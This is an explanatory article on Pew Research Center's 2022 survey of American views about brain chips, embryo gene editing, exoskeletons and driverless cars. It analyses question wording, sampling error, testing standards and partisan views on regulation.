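# Pew's 2022 findings on whether new technologies will be used too early and regulated enough

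## The 2022 Pew survey and the questions it asked

In November 2021 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 10,260 US adults what they thought of six new technologies. *AI and Human Enhancement* (Rainie, Funk and colleagues, 2022) reported the answers the following March. Four were not yet in wide use: driverless cars, computer chips for the brain, gene editing of human embryos, and robotic exoskeletons, which are powered frames that workers wear to lift heavy loads. The other two technologies were facial recognition by police and the algorithms social media companies use to find false information.

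Three of Pew's questions concern how a society handles new technology. Pew asked whether brain chips would come into use before anyone fully understood their health effects. It asked whether each of the four technologies should meet a higher testing standard than comparable products do. It also asked whether people worried more that government would regulate too much or too little. These questions sound similar, so it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

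### Pew and the report's authors

Pew is a subsidiary of The Pew Charitable Trusts, its main funder. It describes itself as a nonpartisan "fact tank" that takes no policy positions, so it reports what the public thinks about regulation without recommending any.

Cary Funk was Pew's director of science and society research when the 2022 report came out. She trained as a social psychologist and ran national surveys on science and biotechnology at Virginia Commonwealth University before joining Pew. The Aspen Institute's staff profile, *Cary Funk, Ph.D*, lists her later post as senior adviser for public engagement with science. She shares the report's byline with Lee Rainie, who directed Pew's research on the internet and technology, and Monica Anderson and Alec Tyson, who were both associate directors.

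The acknowledgements list twelve primary researchers, including the four authors, and the recommended citation names the Center rather than any individual. Pew also spoke with nine outside experts while developing the questionnaire, including the bioethicist Arthur Caplan and Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute. The report's percentages measure how American adults answered, not what Funk personally thinks about brain chips or how government should treat them.

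### Who answered, and how precise the figures are

Pew ran the survey from 1 to 7 November 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so few respondents can have had a conversational AI system in mind. In a general question on AI, Pew described it as computer programs "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do" and gave speech and picture recognition as examples.

The respondents belong to the American Trends Panel, Pew's standing online panel of US adults. Pew recruits members by random sampling, so people cannot sign themselves up. It recruited by telephone until 2017 and has since written to randomly selected home addresses. Pew gives members without home internet a tablet and a connection, and all members can answer in English or Spanish.

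Two very different response rates describe this survey, and both are correct. Pew invited 11,492 panel members and 10,260 of them answered, which is 89%. But these were people who had already agreed to take surveys. Rainie, Funk and colleagues (2022), in *Methodology*, also give a cumulative rate, which counts everyone who dropped out or refused on the way to this survey, and it is 3%. The arithmetic is a chain of shares. About 12% of the people in Pew's recruitment samples answered the recruitment survey; 69% of those whom Pew then invited joined the panel; 42% of those who joined were still active in November 2021; and 89% of the active members answered:

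0.12 × 0.69 × 0.42 × 0.89 ≈ 0.03

With a response rate of 3%, the people who stayed in the panel may differ from those who never answered. To reduce this problem, Pew gives more weight to answers from underrepresented groups and less to answers from overrepresented ones, so that the sample matches the adult population on age, gender, education, race, region, party, religion and several other traits. These include how often people use the internet, which matters in a survey about technology. But if people who refuse surveys are also warier of new technology than others of the same age, education and party, weighting will not remove that difference, and nobody can tell from the survey how large it is.

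The margin of error is narrower in scope. It is the range around a figure that random sampling alone could produce, and Pew states it at the 95% confidence level. For the whole sample it is 1.6 percentage points either way. However, Pew put none of the three questions to the whole sample. It split the respondents at random into two halves:

- Form 1, with 5,153 people, answered on the AI applications, including driverless cars.
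- Form 2, with 5,107 people, answered on human enhancement: brain chips, gene editing and exoskeletons.

The margin of error for each half of the sample is 2.3 points, so a result of 50% on Form 2 is compatible with a true figure between 47.7% and 52.3%. A simple random sample of 5,107 people would have a margin of about 1.4 points, but Pew's is larger because it accounts for the precision lost through weighting. Smaller groups have wider margins. On one form, the margin is 3.3 points for Republicans and 3.2 for Democrats, including independents who lean towards each party.

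The split also limits which comparisons are possible. The same 5,107 people judged brain chips, gene editing and exoskeletons, so researchers can examine how a person's answers on the three are related. Nobody answered the detailed questions on both driverless cars and brain chips, so comparing those two technologies means comparing two groups of people, with a combined sampling error of a little over 3 points. Because Pew drew the halves at random, the groups should otherwise be alike.

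None of these margins of error covers the effect of question wording. Pew warns that wording can introduce error or bias, and wording greatly affects answers about technologies that most people have barely heard of.

### The four technologies as Pew described them

Before answering questions about each technology, respondents read a vignette that described it in one to three sentences. Pew used vignettes to tie opinions to a specific use, since people may welcome a technology for one purpose and reject it for another. Pew Research Center's *Topline* (2022), which lists every question with its results, includes the full vignettes.

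Pew told respondents that driverless cars have software that lets them operate with computer assistance, and that "in the future" they should be able to drive entirely on their own. By early 2026, driverless cars were already running on some American roads, but only 5% of US adults had ridden in one, according to a Pew survey that February.

The vignette on brain chips described chips, still under development, that surgeons could implant in a person's brain. In the future these could allow people "to far more quickly and accurately process information". The vignette did not use the word "healthy", but it described enhancement for people with no medical need. Rainie and colleagues explain that they chose faster thinking as the purpose and set aside therapeutic uses, such as restoring movement after a spinal cord injury. The devices that existed in 2021, including cochlear implants for hearing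 and implants that control tremor in Parkinson's disease, were all therapeutic.

In a separate question near the end of the brain-chip block, 77% favoured implants that would help paralysed people to move. Only 13% thought that widespread use of the chips described in the vignette, which were for quicker thinking, would be a good idea for society. The questions were worded differently, so the gap is not an exact measure of how opinion varied with the chips' purpose, but it is too large to ignore when reading the results. Any figure from the survey about "brain chips" refers to chips for quicker thinking unless Pew specified another use.

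The gene editing vignette was about changing the DNA of embryos to greatly reduce a baby's lifetime risk of serious disease. Pew asked separately about treating a disease that a person already has and about choosing a baby's looks.

Pew described robotic exoskeletons as wearable devices that greatly increase a person's strength, for use in manual jobs such as manufacturing or construction. It added that they "could include" an AI system to help guide them.

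The exoskeleton vignette is the only one of the four that contains the words "artificial intelligence". Pew classed driverless cars as an AI application, but the description respondents read mentioned only software and computer assistance. The vignettes on brain chips and gene editing do not mention AI.

Many respondents probably knew little about the technology beyond what was in the vignette. When asked how much they had heard or read about the idea, 62% answered "nothing at all" for brain chips, 57% for exoskeletons and 44% for gene editing, but only 12% for driverless cars.

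### The wording of the three questions

The survey asked respondents to suppose that brain chips had become widespread and to judge how likely four possible consequences were. The **early-use question** was whether the chips "would be used before we fully understand how they affect people's health". The other three consequences were higher productivity at work, more innovation, and the loss of natural differences between people. For each consequence, respondents could answer that it definitely would happen, probably would, probably would not or definitely would not.

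Pew asked the early-use question only about brain chips, so the 2022 survey has no figure for how many Americans expected driverless cars, gene editing or exoskeletons to come into use too early. Each of those technologies also had a list of four consequences, but with different items. The list for driverless cars included job losses among drivers and hacking that puts safety at risk. The list for gene editing included the prospect that some people would use the techniques in morally unacceptable ways. That item is the closest to the early-use question, but it is about misuse, which can happen even when a technique's health effects are well known.

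The **testing question** covered all four technologies. Respondents chose between testing for safety and effectiveness under "existing standards" for a comparable product and testing under "a higher standard". Pew compared brain chips with medical devices and exoskeletons with workplace equipment. It did not explain what the existing standards require, so a respondent could prefer a higher standard without knowing how strict the present one is. A standard "higher" than the rules for workplace equipment may also differ in strictness from one "higher" than the rules for medical treatments.

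The **regulation question** also covered all four and the two applications already in use. Pew again asked respondents to suppose that the technology had become widespread, and asked whether their "greater concern" was that government "will go too far" or "will not go far enough" in regulating its use.

| Technology | Form | Early-use question | Testing question (product for comparison) | Regulation question |
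|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | 1 | No | Yes (regular passenger vehicles) | Yes |
| Brain chips | 2 | Yes | Yes (medical devices) | Yes |
| Gene editing of embryos | 2 | No | Yes (medical treatments) | Yes |
| Robotic exoskeletons | 2 | No | Yes (workplace equipment) | Yes |

The testing and regulation questions are forced choices, with two opposed answers and no middle or "not sure" option. Pew randomized the order of the answers so that neither benefited from always coming first. People could leave a question blank, but they could not record that they had no opinion. Many of them probably had none, or only a weak one. When Pew asked whether widespread use of each technology would be good or bad for society, it included a "not sure" option, and the share of respondents who chose it ranged from 29% for driverless cars to 42% for exoskeletons.

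### A prediction, a preference and a worry

Respondents answer the early-use question with a prediction. Someone who says that brain chips would probably come into use before their health effects are clear may be alarmed or resigned. They may even be untroubled, if they think that some effects only come to light once many people use a device and that the benefits justify the risk. The answer alone does not show which of these attitudes they hold or whether they want anyone to act.

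The testing question measured what respondents wanted to happen. A person can want stricter tests and still expect developers to test well anyway. The question also did not specify who would set the higher standard, so wanting one does not necessarily mean wanting more government regulation. A federal agency, the medical profession or the manufacturers could set it, and Pew asked about each group's role in setting standards in a separate question.

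Pew asked respondents whether they were more concerned that government would go too far in regulating new technologies or that it would not go far enough. Their answers do not show how concerned they were or how much regulation they wanted. Two people who favour the same rules for driverless cars could give opposite answers. One might expect lawmakers to be slow and too friendly to the industry, and answer that government will not go far enough. The other might expect officials to impose too many requirements after the first bad accident, and answer that it will go too far. Each answer combines a view about the right amount of regulation with a forecast of how government will behave.

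A person can therefore, without contradiction, expect brain chips to be used too early, want them tested more strictly than other medical devices, and still fear government overreach more than government inaction.

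## Use before the effects are understood, and the demand for stricter testing

### What people expected of brain chips

Rainie and colleagues found that 78% of Americans expected brain chips to come into use before anyone fully understood their effects on health. This included 36% who thought it would definitely happen and 42% who thought it probably would. Another 20% thought it would not, and 2% gave no answer.

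More people expected new technologies to be used before their effects are understood than expected any of the other three consequences on Pew's list. The loss of natural differences between people came next, at 70%, ahead of higher productivity (62%) and more innovation (59%). People were also more certain about early use. Only about one in ten said that either benefit would definitely happen.

The question about early use did not specify whether the unknown effects would be harmful, but in a later question Pew asked how often the chips would cause unwanted changes in the way the brain works if they became widespread. 51% answered "a lot of the time" and 41% "some of the time". Since 92% expected such changes at least some of the time and 78% expected early use, at least 70% of respondents must have expected both.

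Even so, people accept some procedures that they think carry unexpected risks. In spring 2016, Pew Research Center asked 4,685 adults about elective cosmetic surgery, which was already common. *U.S. Public Wary of Biomedical Technologies to 'Enhance' Human Abilities* (2016) reports that about 71% thought the surgery led to unexpected health problems at least some of the time, yet 62% thought it was an appropriate use of technology for more people to have it.

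### The 2016 version of the question

The same 2016 report, with Cary Funk as lead author, includes an earlier version of the early-use question. That March, Pew asked 4,726 adults about three ways of enhancing healthy people: gene editing of babies, brain chips, and synthetic blood that would carry more oxygen and so increase speed, strength and stamina. Pew Research Center (2016) found that 74% expected brain chips to be used before their effects were understood, and 73% expected this of each of the other two. The 73% for gene editing is the only early-use figure for that technology from either survey.

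The three results were surprisingly close to identical, given how differently people felt about the technologies. While 48% wanted gene editing for their own baby, 32% wanted a brain chip. Familiarity also varied, as 42% had heard nothing about gene editing, compared with 77% for synthetic blood. If people had based their early-use answers on what they knew or felt about each technology, the figures would probably have differed more. They seem more likely to reflect a general belief about how new medical technology reaches the public. Another possible explanation is that some respondents repeated their answers, since each person answered the same item three times in one questionnaire.

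The share for brain chips was 4 points higher in 2021 than in 2016. Sampling error alone would not easily explain this, since the two surveys' margins of 2.2 and 2.3 points combine to about 3.2:

√(2.2² + 2.3²) ≈ 3.2

But Pew had also changed the question.

| | March 2016 | November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| What respondents had to suppose | The chips become available | The chips become widespread |
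| Answers on offer | Likely, not likely | Definitely would, probably would, probably would not, definitely would not |
| What the chips would do | Much improve healthy people's ability to concentrate and process information | Let people process information far more quickly and accurately |
| How people answered | Online or by post | Online |
| Share expecting early use | 74% | 78% |

Any of these changes could have moved the result by a few points. Someone who leaned only slightly towards yes might find it easier to answer "probably would" than "likely". According to Pew Research Center, the 2016 vignette also explained that the implants then in development were for people with an illness or disability, which the 2021 vignette did not mention.

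Rainie and colleagues describe the two wordings as similar but not identical, and they do not call the difference a rise. In the Fortune article *Most people say they're cool with having chips implanted in their brains*, which draws on an interview with co-author Monica Anderson, Vanian also noted that Pew could not directly compare the new survey with older ones. The two surveys do support the looser claim that roughly three-quarters of Americans expected early use on both occasions.

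Pew summarized the 2016 result slightly inaccurately, saying that people expected the technologies to become available before they had been "fully tested or understood". Its press release, *Americans worried about using gene editing, brain chip implants and synthetic blood* (2016), repeated the phrase. The question was about understanding health effects and did not mention testing. These are different because a device can pass every test that regulators require and still have effects that nobody discovers until people have used it for twenty years.

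### Similar figures that measure something else

For the other three technologies, the 2022 report has figures close to 78% that a reader could mistake for early-use results.

The highest figure is for gene editing, where 84% thought that even if some people used it appropriately, others would use it in morally unacceptable ways. This question was about misuse, and respondents decided for themselves what was unacceptable. Many may have been thinking of editing a baby to be more attractive, which 74% opposed in a separate question.

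For driverless cars, 76% expected that hackers would easily break into the computer systems in ways that put safety at risk. This worry is about deliberate attacks, and engineers might know of a weakness long before anyone exploited it.

On exoskeletons, 73% of respondents thought workers would lose strength by relying on the devices too much. This is a health concern, but it predicts a specific effect, whereas the early-use question was about effects that nobody yet understands. Even if manufacturers studied muscle loss thoroughly before selling exoskeletons, workers might still lose strength.

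Ranking the four technologies by these figures would therefore mean comparing answers to four different questions.

### How many wanted a higher testing standard

Pew asked about testing standards for all four technologies in nearly the same words, so the answers can be compared. Large majorities wanted a higher standard for each technology.

| Technology | Higher standard | Existing standards | No answer |
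|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | 87% | 11% | 1% |
| Brain chips | 83% | 13% | 3% |
| Gene editing of embryos | 80% | 17% | 2% |
| Robotic exoskeletons | 72% | 26% | 2% |

For driverless cars that is about eight to one, and for exoskeletons a little under three to one.

Dislike of the technologies cannot explain most of the answers, though some respondents may have chosen the higher standard to obstruct a technology they disliked. For gene editing, 80% wanted a higher testing standard and only 30% called its widespread use a bad idea for society, so at least half of all respondents wanted stricter tests without calling it a bad idea. The same subtraction gives at least 48% for exoskeletons and 43% for driverless cars, but a minimum of only 27% for brain chips, which 56% called a bad idea.

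### What the existing standards require

US law treats the four kinds of product that Pew used for comparison very differently.

**Driverless cars.** A carmaker does not need the government's approval to sell a new model. Under a 1966 law, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them. NHTSA can test cars that are already on sale and order recalls. A higher standard could require official approval before sale, as the European Union does even for ordinary cars.

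The American standards also cover the vehicle itself, including its brakes, lamps and windscreen wipers, but not how well it is driven. NHTSA has acknowledged that they date from a time when every vehicle had a human driver. States tested drivers through licensing. In 2021 a driverless car could therefore meet every federal standard without a federal test of its driving, although some states, including California, required permits. Respondents who wanted someone to test the driving had little choice but to pick "a higher standard", even if they thought the rules for ordinary cars were strict enough.

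The United States still had no federal standard for automated driving in July 2026. That month, NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for the first one in *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. The agency had studied how 81 of its standards might apply to automated vehicles and had begun amending several of them for cars without manual controls. Congress also had numerous proposed bills in June 2026 that could create a federal framework for automated vehicles, according to the law firm Covington's review, *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

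Manufacturers whose vehicles do not meet the standards can apply for an exemption. In July 2026 NHTSA gave a temporary one to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, for up to 2,500 vehicles a year over two years. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) lists four legal grounds for such exemptions, two of which require safety "at least equal" to what the standard or an ordinary vehicle provides. That requirement is closer to the option that 11% of Pew's respondents chose than to the one that 87% chose. However, NHTSA can attach operating conditions to an exemption and change them as the technology develops.

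In Pew's survey, 71% said they would find driverless cars more acceptable if regular accident reports were required. A few months before the survey, NHTSA had ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. Until then, it had often learned of these crashes from the media or the police. In 2025 it narrowed the order, dropping some types of crash that had seldom led to follow-up, but companies must still report most of the crashes they had to report before.

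**Brain chips.** Medical devices face closer scrutiny than cars. The Food and Drug Administration sorts them by risk. For many moderate-risk devices, the maker only has to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For the riskiest, such as implants that control Parkinson's tremor, the maker must submit evidence of safety and effectiveness and wait for approval. The phrase "existing standards for medical devices" covers both routes.

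An enhancement chip could have trouble meeting even the existing rules. The FDA weighs a device's probable benefit to health against its probable risks, and thinking faster would do little for a healthy person's health. Companies have started with patients instead. Vanian reported in 2022 that Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, hoped to begin a clinical trial that year. In 2023, the FDA allowed it to begin a trial in people with paralysis.

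Companies need the FDA's permission to run a trial of gene editing in existing patients and its approval to sell the treatment. In December 2023 the agency approved the first treatment to use the gene-editing tool CRISPR, for sickle cell disease.

Since December 2015, Congress has included a clause in the FDA's budget that forbids the agency to consider any application for a trial in which researchers deliberately make heritable changes to a human embryo. The clause lapses unless Congress renews it with each budget. While it is in force, nobody can lawfully begin such a trial, so the existing standards for medical treatments are never applied. Neither of Pew's options described that situation. Someone who chose "a higher standard" might have been asking for less restriction than the law already imposed, since a treatment could pass even a very strict test.

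When Pew ran its survey, no federal workplace standard specifically covered exoskeletons. The rules on workplace equipment mostly bind employers. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires them to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards, and it has detailed rules for particular machines, such as forklifts. It does not approve most equipment before sale, although some electrical products need certification from a private laboratory. However, a rehabilitation exoskeleton that helps a paralysed person walk is a medical device and goes through the FDA.

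The demand for a higher standard does not follow the strictness of these rules. Neither exoskeletons nor driverless cars need approval before sale, yet exoskeletons came last in the table and driverless cars came first. This suggests that respondents were not responding to known gaps in the rules. They may have been thinking about who would get hurt. A badly tested exoskeleton mainly endangers the worker who wears it, while a badly tested car endangers everyone on the road, and 45% said they would not be comfortable sharing the road with driverless cars. Pew did not ask people for their reasons, so this is only a guess.

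### What a stricter test would cost

Pew did not mention to respondents that stricter testing takes time and money and can keep a useful product from people who need it. Most people will say they want something dangerous tested more carefully if they don't have to weigh these drawbacks.

That explanation seems incomplete, because it would lead to similar answers for every technology. The answers ranged from 72% for exoskeletons to 87% for driverless cars, a much wider spread than sampling error would produce. Among people who judged both exoskeletons and brain chips, the gap was 11 points, so at least 11% of them wanted a higher standard for brain chips but did not say so about exoskeletons.

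This is good evidence that some people weighed each technology separately. It is much weaker evidence of what they would give up for stricter testing, because a person can judge brain chips more dangerous than exoskeletons without considering that tradeoff.

Pew did mention a drawback in two other questions in the survey. In one, it asked whether manufacturers should make exoskeletons only if they fit a wide range of body types, even if that raised the price. Some 40% said yes, 17% preferred cheaper devices that fitted typical workers, and 41% were not sure. In the other, Pew asked whether social media companies should put accuracy or speed first when they use algorithms to find false information. Respondents chose accuracy by 69% to 28%, even though Pew warned that some false information would stay up for longer. So mentioning a drawback does not always eliminate a majority. The exoskeleton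 question had a "not sure" option and the social media question did not, which probably explains part of the difference in results.

In its 2016 survey, Pew asked how people would feel about gene editing if developing it required tests on human embryos. This would make it less acceptable to 54% of respondents and more acceptable to 11%. Scientists probably couldn't test embryo editing to a higher standard without experimenting on embryos, so some of the 80% who asked for a higher standard in 2021 might have objected to the research needed to meet it.

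In the 2021 survey, 39% thought that widespread use of driverless cars would reduce deaths and injuries on the roads, and 87% wanted a higher testing standard for them. At least 26% must therefore have held both views. If they are right about safety, every year of extra testing means more people killed or injured by human drivers. They may think the wait is worth it, or they may not have connected the two answers. Pew did not ask how long a delay they would accept.

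## Whether government will regulate too much or too little

### The national results

Between 72% and 87% of respondents wanted a higher testing standard, but they agreed far less about regulation. Rainie and colleagues found that one answer clearly led only for driverless cars, where more people worried that government would regulate too little than too much.

| Technology | Not far enough | Too far | No answer | Lead for "not far enough" |
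|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | 55% | 43% | 3% | +12 |
| Brain chips | 50% | 47% | 3% | +3 |
| Gene editing of embryos | 51% | 47% | 2% | +4 |
| Robotic exoskeletons | 48% | 49% | 3% | −1 |

Each percentage has a margin of error of 2.3 points, but the margin for a lead is wider. If a sample happens to include too many people who give one answer, it probably includes too few who give the other, so the error affects the lead twice. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* therefore advises roughly doubling the margin. Here it comes to slightly less than double, because about 3% of people chose neither answer:

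2 × 2.3 × √0.97 ≈ 4.5

The 12-point lead for driverless cars is far outside this margin. The other three leads are inside it, so the survey cannot show which worry was more common for brain chips, gene editing or exoskeletons. Opinion on these may still have been uneven. On gene editing, the true result could range from a tie to a lead of about 8 points for "not far enough".

Pew also asked about the two technologies already in use. For social media algorithms, clearly more people were concerned that government would not go far enough in regulating them (53%) than that it would go too far (44%). For police use of facial recognition, the split was too close to give either side a clear lead, at 51% to 47%. Familiarity does not explain the difference, since about as many people had heard of one technology as the other.

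### Opposed majorities in the two parties

Pew Research Center's summary of the survey, *5 key themes in Americans’ views about AI and human enhancement*, describes Americans as "often closely divided" on regulation. This is true of the country as a whole, but neither party was closely divided. On all six technologies, most Democrats worried that government would not go far enough in regulating them, while most Republicans worried that it would go too far.

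| Technology | Democrats: "not far enough" | Republicans: "not far enough" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | 69% | 39% | 30 points |
| Brain chips | 64% | 36% | 28 points |
| Gene editing of embryos | 63% | 37% | 26 points |
| Robotic exoskeletons | 65% | 31% | 34 points |

Exoskeletons had the most even national result and the widest gap between the parties. After weighting, Democrats made up 51% of Pew's full sample and Republicans 42%. Multiplying each party's answers by its size shows how much it contributed to the national figures:

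Not far enough: (0.51 × 65) + (0.42 × 31) ≈ 33 + 13 = 46

Too far: (0.51 × 33) + (0.42 × 67) ≈ 17 + 28 = 45

The overall totals are 48% and 49%, nearly even because large majorities of the two parties' supporters hold opposite views. These totals include the remaining 7% of respondents, who did not lean towards either party or did not state a preference.

Both Republicans and Democrats were more likely to say government regulation would not go far enough for driverless cars than for the other three technologies. Still, 59% of Republicans worried more about overregulation, unlike the majority of Americans.

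NHPR's news story *Here's how Americans view facial recognition and driverless cars* reported NPR's averages of the party figures for all six technologies. On average, 61% of Republicans feared too much regulation and 64% of Democrats feared too little. The story presented this as opinion on regulating AI, but the averages include brain chips and gene editing, which Pew had described to respondents without mentioning AI. Behind these averages, the Republican share also varied by technology, from 56% for social media algorithms to 67% for exoskeletons.

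### People who wanted stricter tests and feared overregulation

Some people must have wanted stricter tests for exoskeletons while worrying more about too much regulation than too little. The first answer had 72% and the second 49%, which add up to more than 100%:

72 + 49 − 100 = 21

At least 21% of respondents therefore gave both answers. The minimum is higher for the other technologies.

| Technology | Wanted a higher testing standard | Feared government would go too far | Gave both answers (minimum) |
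|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | 87% | 43% | 30% |
| Brain chips | 83% | 47% | 30% |
| Gene editing of embryos | 80% | 47% | 27% |
| Robotic exoskeletons | 72% | 49% | 21% |

Sampling error could move these minimums by a few points, and the actual overlap could be much larger, up to 43% for driverless cars and 49% for exoskeletons. For driverless cars, at least 30% of respondents both thought regulation would go too far and wanted the cars tested to a higher standard than ordinary ones. That is about 70% or more of the 43% who feared overregulation.

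At least 69% of Republicans must have wanted stricter tests for driverless cars. Only 13% of all respondents did not choose the higher standard, and even if all of them had been Republicans, they would have made up 31% of the party. Most Republicans also feared that government would go too far.

On brain chips, 78% of respondents said the chips would come into use before anyone understood the health effects, 83% wanted a higher testing standard, and 47% worried more that government would regulate too much than too little. The shares who did not give each answer (22%, 17% and 53%) add up to 92%, so at least 8% of respondents gave all three.

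### Who should set the standards

One explanation is that people wanted strict standards but did not want government to take the lead in setting them. Pew asked how much of a role various groups should have in setting standards for how each technology is used. Respondents rated each group separately, so they could give a major role to several. These are the shares who favoured a major role:

| Technology | Users | Developers | Third group | Federal agencies |
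|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | 54% | 62% | 25% (dealerships) | 53% |
| Brain chips | 65% | 46% | 64% (doctors who implant them) | 44% |
| Gene editing of embryos | 55% | 44% | 67% (medical scientists) | 41% |
| Robotic exoskeletons | 67% | 55% | 49% (employers) | 35% |

Federal agencies came last for three of the four technologies, but were only 2 or 3 points behind the developers of brain chips and gene editing. For driverless cars, agencies were almost level with users and well ahead of dealerships. People tended to prefer those who would use the technology or had expert knowledge of it.

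Few people said federal agencies should have no role, from 14% for driverless cars to 27% for brain chips. Among Republicans, 38% wanted the agencies to have a major role in standards for driverless cars and 20% wanted them to have none. Since 59% of Republicans feared overregulation of these cars, at least 39% must have feared it but not wanted to exclude federal agencies.

Some Democrats also gave answers that seem to conflict. On exoskeletons, 65% worried that government would not go far enough in regulating them, but only 46% wanted federal agencies to have a major role in setting standards. At least 19% therefore feared too little regulation without wanting a major federal role. Pew's wording may partly explain this. The regulation question asked about "government" and the standards question about "federal government agencies", so a respondent could have been thinking of state government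 in the first. Rainie and colleagues note that some states had already banned employers from requiring workers to have microchips or other implants.

### Rules that would make the technologies more acceptable

People may also dislike the idea of government regulation more than they dislike particular rules. Pew asked whether certain conditions would make each technology more acceptable, less acceptable or neither. Several of the conditions for driverless cars and exoskeletons were requirements that government might impose:

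- For driverless cars, 71% said regular accident reports would make them more acceptable, 70% said this of labels identifying them as driverless, 67% of dedicated lanes, and 57% of having someone with a driving licence in the car.
- For exoskeletons, 68% said this of a licence to operate one, and 59% of a rule that employers could use them only to improve safety and not to raise productivity.

No more than 14% said that any of these conditions would make the technology less acceptable. Since 68% would be more accepting of exoskeletons if operators needed a licence and 49% worried about overregulation, at least 17% gave both answers, by the same overlap calculation as before. For accident reports on driverless cars, the minimum is 14%. These people worried about too much regulation but were more accepting of a technology when it came with a specific rule that had an obvious purpose.

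However, people who said a rule would make a technology "more acceptable" did not necessarily support the rule. A person who wants no driverless cars might find them slightly less objectionable with accident reports. Pew also did not say what the conditions would cost, and dedicated lanes could be very expensive.

The conditions for brain chips were about design. The chips would be more acceptable to 59% of respondents if people could turn the effects on and off, and to 53% if they didn't require surgery. Engineers would have to make either feature possible before government could require it.

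Gene editing would be more acceptable to 53% of respondents if doctors used it only in adults who could consent. That would rule out editing embryos, the use Pew had described. The share was 49% if people could choose which diseases to target, and 48% if the changes were prevented from passing to future generations.

### Whether people had opinions to report

Although 57% of respondents had heard nothing about exoskeletons and 42% were not sure whether they would be good for society, only 3% left the regulation question blank. At least 54% therefore chose between too much and too little regulation of a device they had heard nothing about.

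People sometimes give opinions about things that do not exist. George Bishop, a researcher at the University of Cincinnati, asked Americans about repealing the "1975 public affairs act", which he had invented. About a third were for or against it, according to *Other problems with polls*. A British study, *Fictitious issues revisited*, found that a significant minority also gave opinions on imaginary policies. People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to do so, perhaps because they felt they should have a view.

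The comparison is not exact, because exoskeletons are real and Pew told people what they were. The USA Patriot Act is a closer case, since it was a real law that the public knew little about. In *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions*, Best and McDermott used experiments on the Act to examine how pollsters can end up "manufacturing, rather than measuring, public opinion".

Pollsters have a serious reason to leave out "don't know", because people who do have an opinion may choose it to avoid working out their answer. In *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, Krosnick and colleagues (2002) examined nine experiments from three household surveys and found that the option appealed most to people with the least education. They concluded that offering it reduced the number of usable answers without improving the rest. Many polling organisations have followed their advice to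 leave it out.

More recent evidence is mixed. Elkjær and Wlezien, in *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024), put eight policy questions to 4,810 Americans online and offered "don't know" to a random half. They expected people without an opinion to guess if they had to answer, which would push results towards 50–50. The option changed the balance of opinion on some issues, generally by 1 to 3 points. It mattered mainly on less prominent issues and for people who knew little about politics. Among people who gave an opinion, those offered "don't know" were also more confident in their answer.

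One participant answered "don't know" to a question about the federal estate tax, but that option was missing when the question came up again. The participant complained to the researchers and asked them to treat the second answer as "forced and therefore invalid".

An effect of 1 to 3 points would not change the result for driverless cars. Even if 3% of respondents moved from "not far enough" to "too far", "not far enough" would still lead by 6 points. For the other technologies, a change of that size could turn a near tie into a small lead for either side. The effect could also be larger for exoskeletons than for the issues Elkjær and Wlezien tested, which included abortion and the minimum wage.

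Democrats and Republicans were 34 points apart on exoskeletons, a gap that would not be expected if everyone had picked an answer at random. Many people probably relied on their general view of government. Someone who knows nothing about exoskeletons can still be confident that officials regulate too much. Rainie and colleagues similarly describe the party difference on gene editing as consistent with broader views on regulation.

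Many respondents could still have been guessing. Random guesses would split about evenly between the two answers, so a party could have up to twice as many guessers as people who chose its less common answer. On exoskeletons, 31% of Republicans answered "not far enough" and 33% of Democrats answered "too far", so up to 62% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats could have been guessing if everyone else gave their party's more common answer. The real shares are probably much lower, since some people in each party must sincerely disagree with the majority, but the survey cannot show how much lower.

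Answers that rest on a general view of government could also change once people know more about a technology. Among people who had heard at least a little about exoskeletons, 48% thought they would be good for society and 23% thought they would be bad. Among those who had heard nothing, 22% thought they would be good, 26% thought they would be bad and 52% were not sure. People who already like technology may read more about it, so this does not mean that more information would make everyone more favourable. The people who had heard most about social media algorithms were more negative than positive about them.

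In *Contemporary Issues with Public Policy Polls*, Moore (2011) observed that pollsters seem to have no policy on when to offer "not sure" as an answer. Pew's survey fits that description, since it offered the option on some questions about exoskeletons but not on regulation. Groeneman (2011) replied to Moore in *Some Reflections on “Contemporary Issues with Public Policy Polls”*, proposing that pollsters may leave the option out if all or nearly all respondents can reasonably be expected to have a view already.

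Driverless cars come closest to passing the test, because 88% of respondents had heard at least a little about them, though not necessarily about how government might regulate them. Brain chips and exoskeletons fail if respondents must have a view about the technology itself. They might pass if a general view about government regulation is enough, but then the answers are weak evidence of what respondents think about either technology in particular.

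## What the answers say about support for regulating AI

Most respondents wanted stricter tests for every technology, and more of them feared too little regulation of driverless cars than too much. These results show that the American public wants government to regulate AI only if people feel the same way about AI in general as about these particular technologies, and would still want rules if the rules had drawbacks.

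### The AI applications in the 2022 survey

The results for brain chips and gene editing are weak evidence about AI, because Pew did not present either technology as AI. The applications it did class as AI provide better evidence. "Not far enough" led by 12 points for driverless cars and 9 for social media algorithms, but its 4-point lead for police facial recognition was within the margin of error. Opinion on AI applications leaned slightly towards more regulation in 2021.

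It is also hard to know what respondents wanted government to do. Police are part of government, so someone who distrusts government might want tighter rules on facial recognition. Rainie and colleagues found that seven in ten people thought the algorithms were leading to the censorship of political views. Respondents could have answered that government would not go far enough because they wanted it to make companies remove more false information, or because they wanted it to stop companies removing so much.

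People's feelings about AI depended greatly on what it would do. In the same survey, 57% said they would be excited about AI that could do household chores, while 75% said they would be concerned about AI that could know people's thoughts and behaviours. They were more evenly split on AI that could diagnose medical problems, with 40% excited and 35% concerned. Someone's opinion of driverless cars is a poor guide to what they think of other kinds of AI.

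Concern about AI did not go together with a wish for more regulation. Among Republicans, 45% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 31% of Democrats. Yet most Republicans feared that every technology in the survey would be overregulated, while most Democrats feared underregulation.

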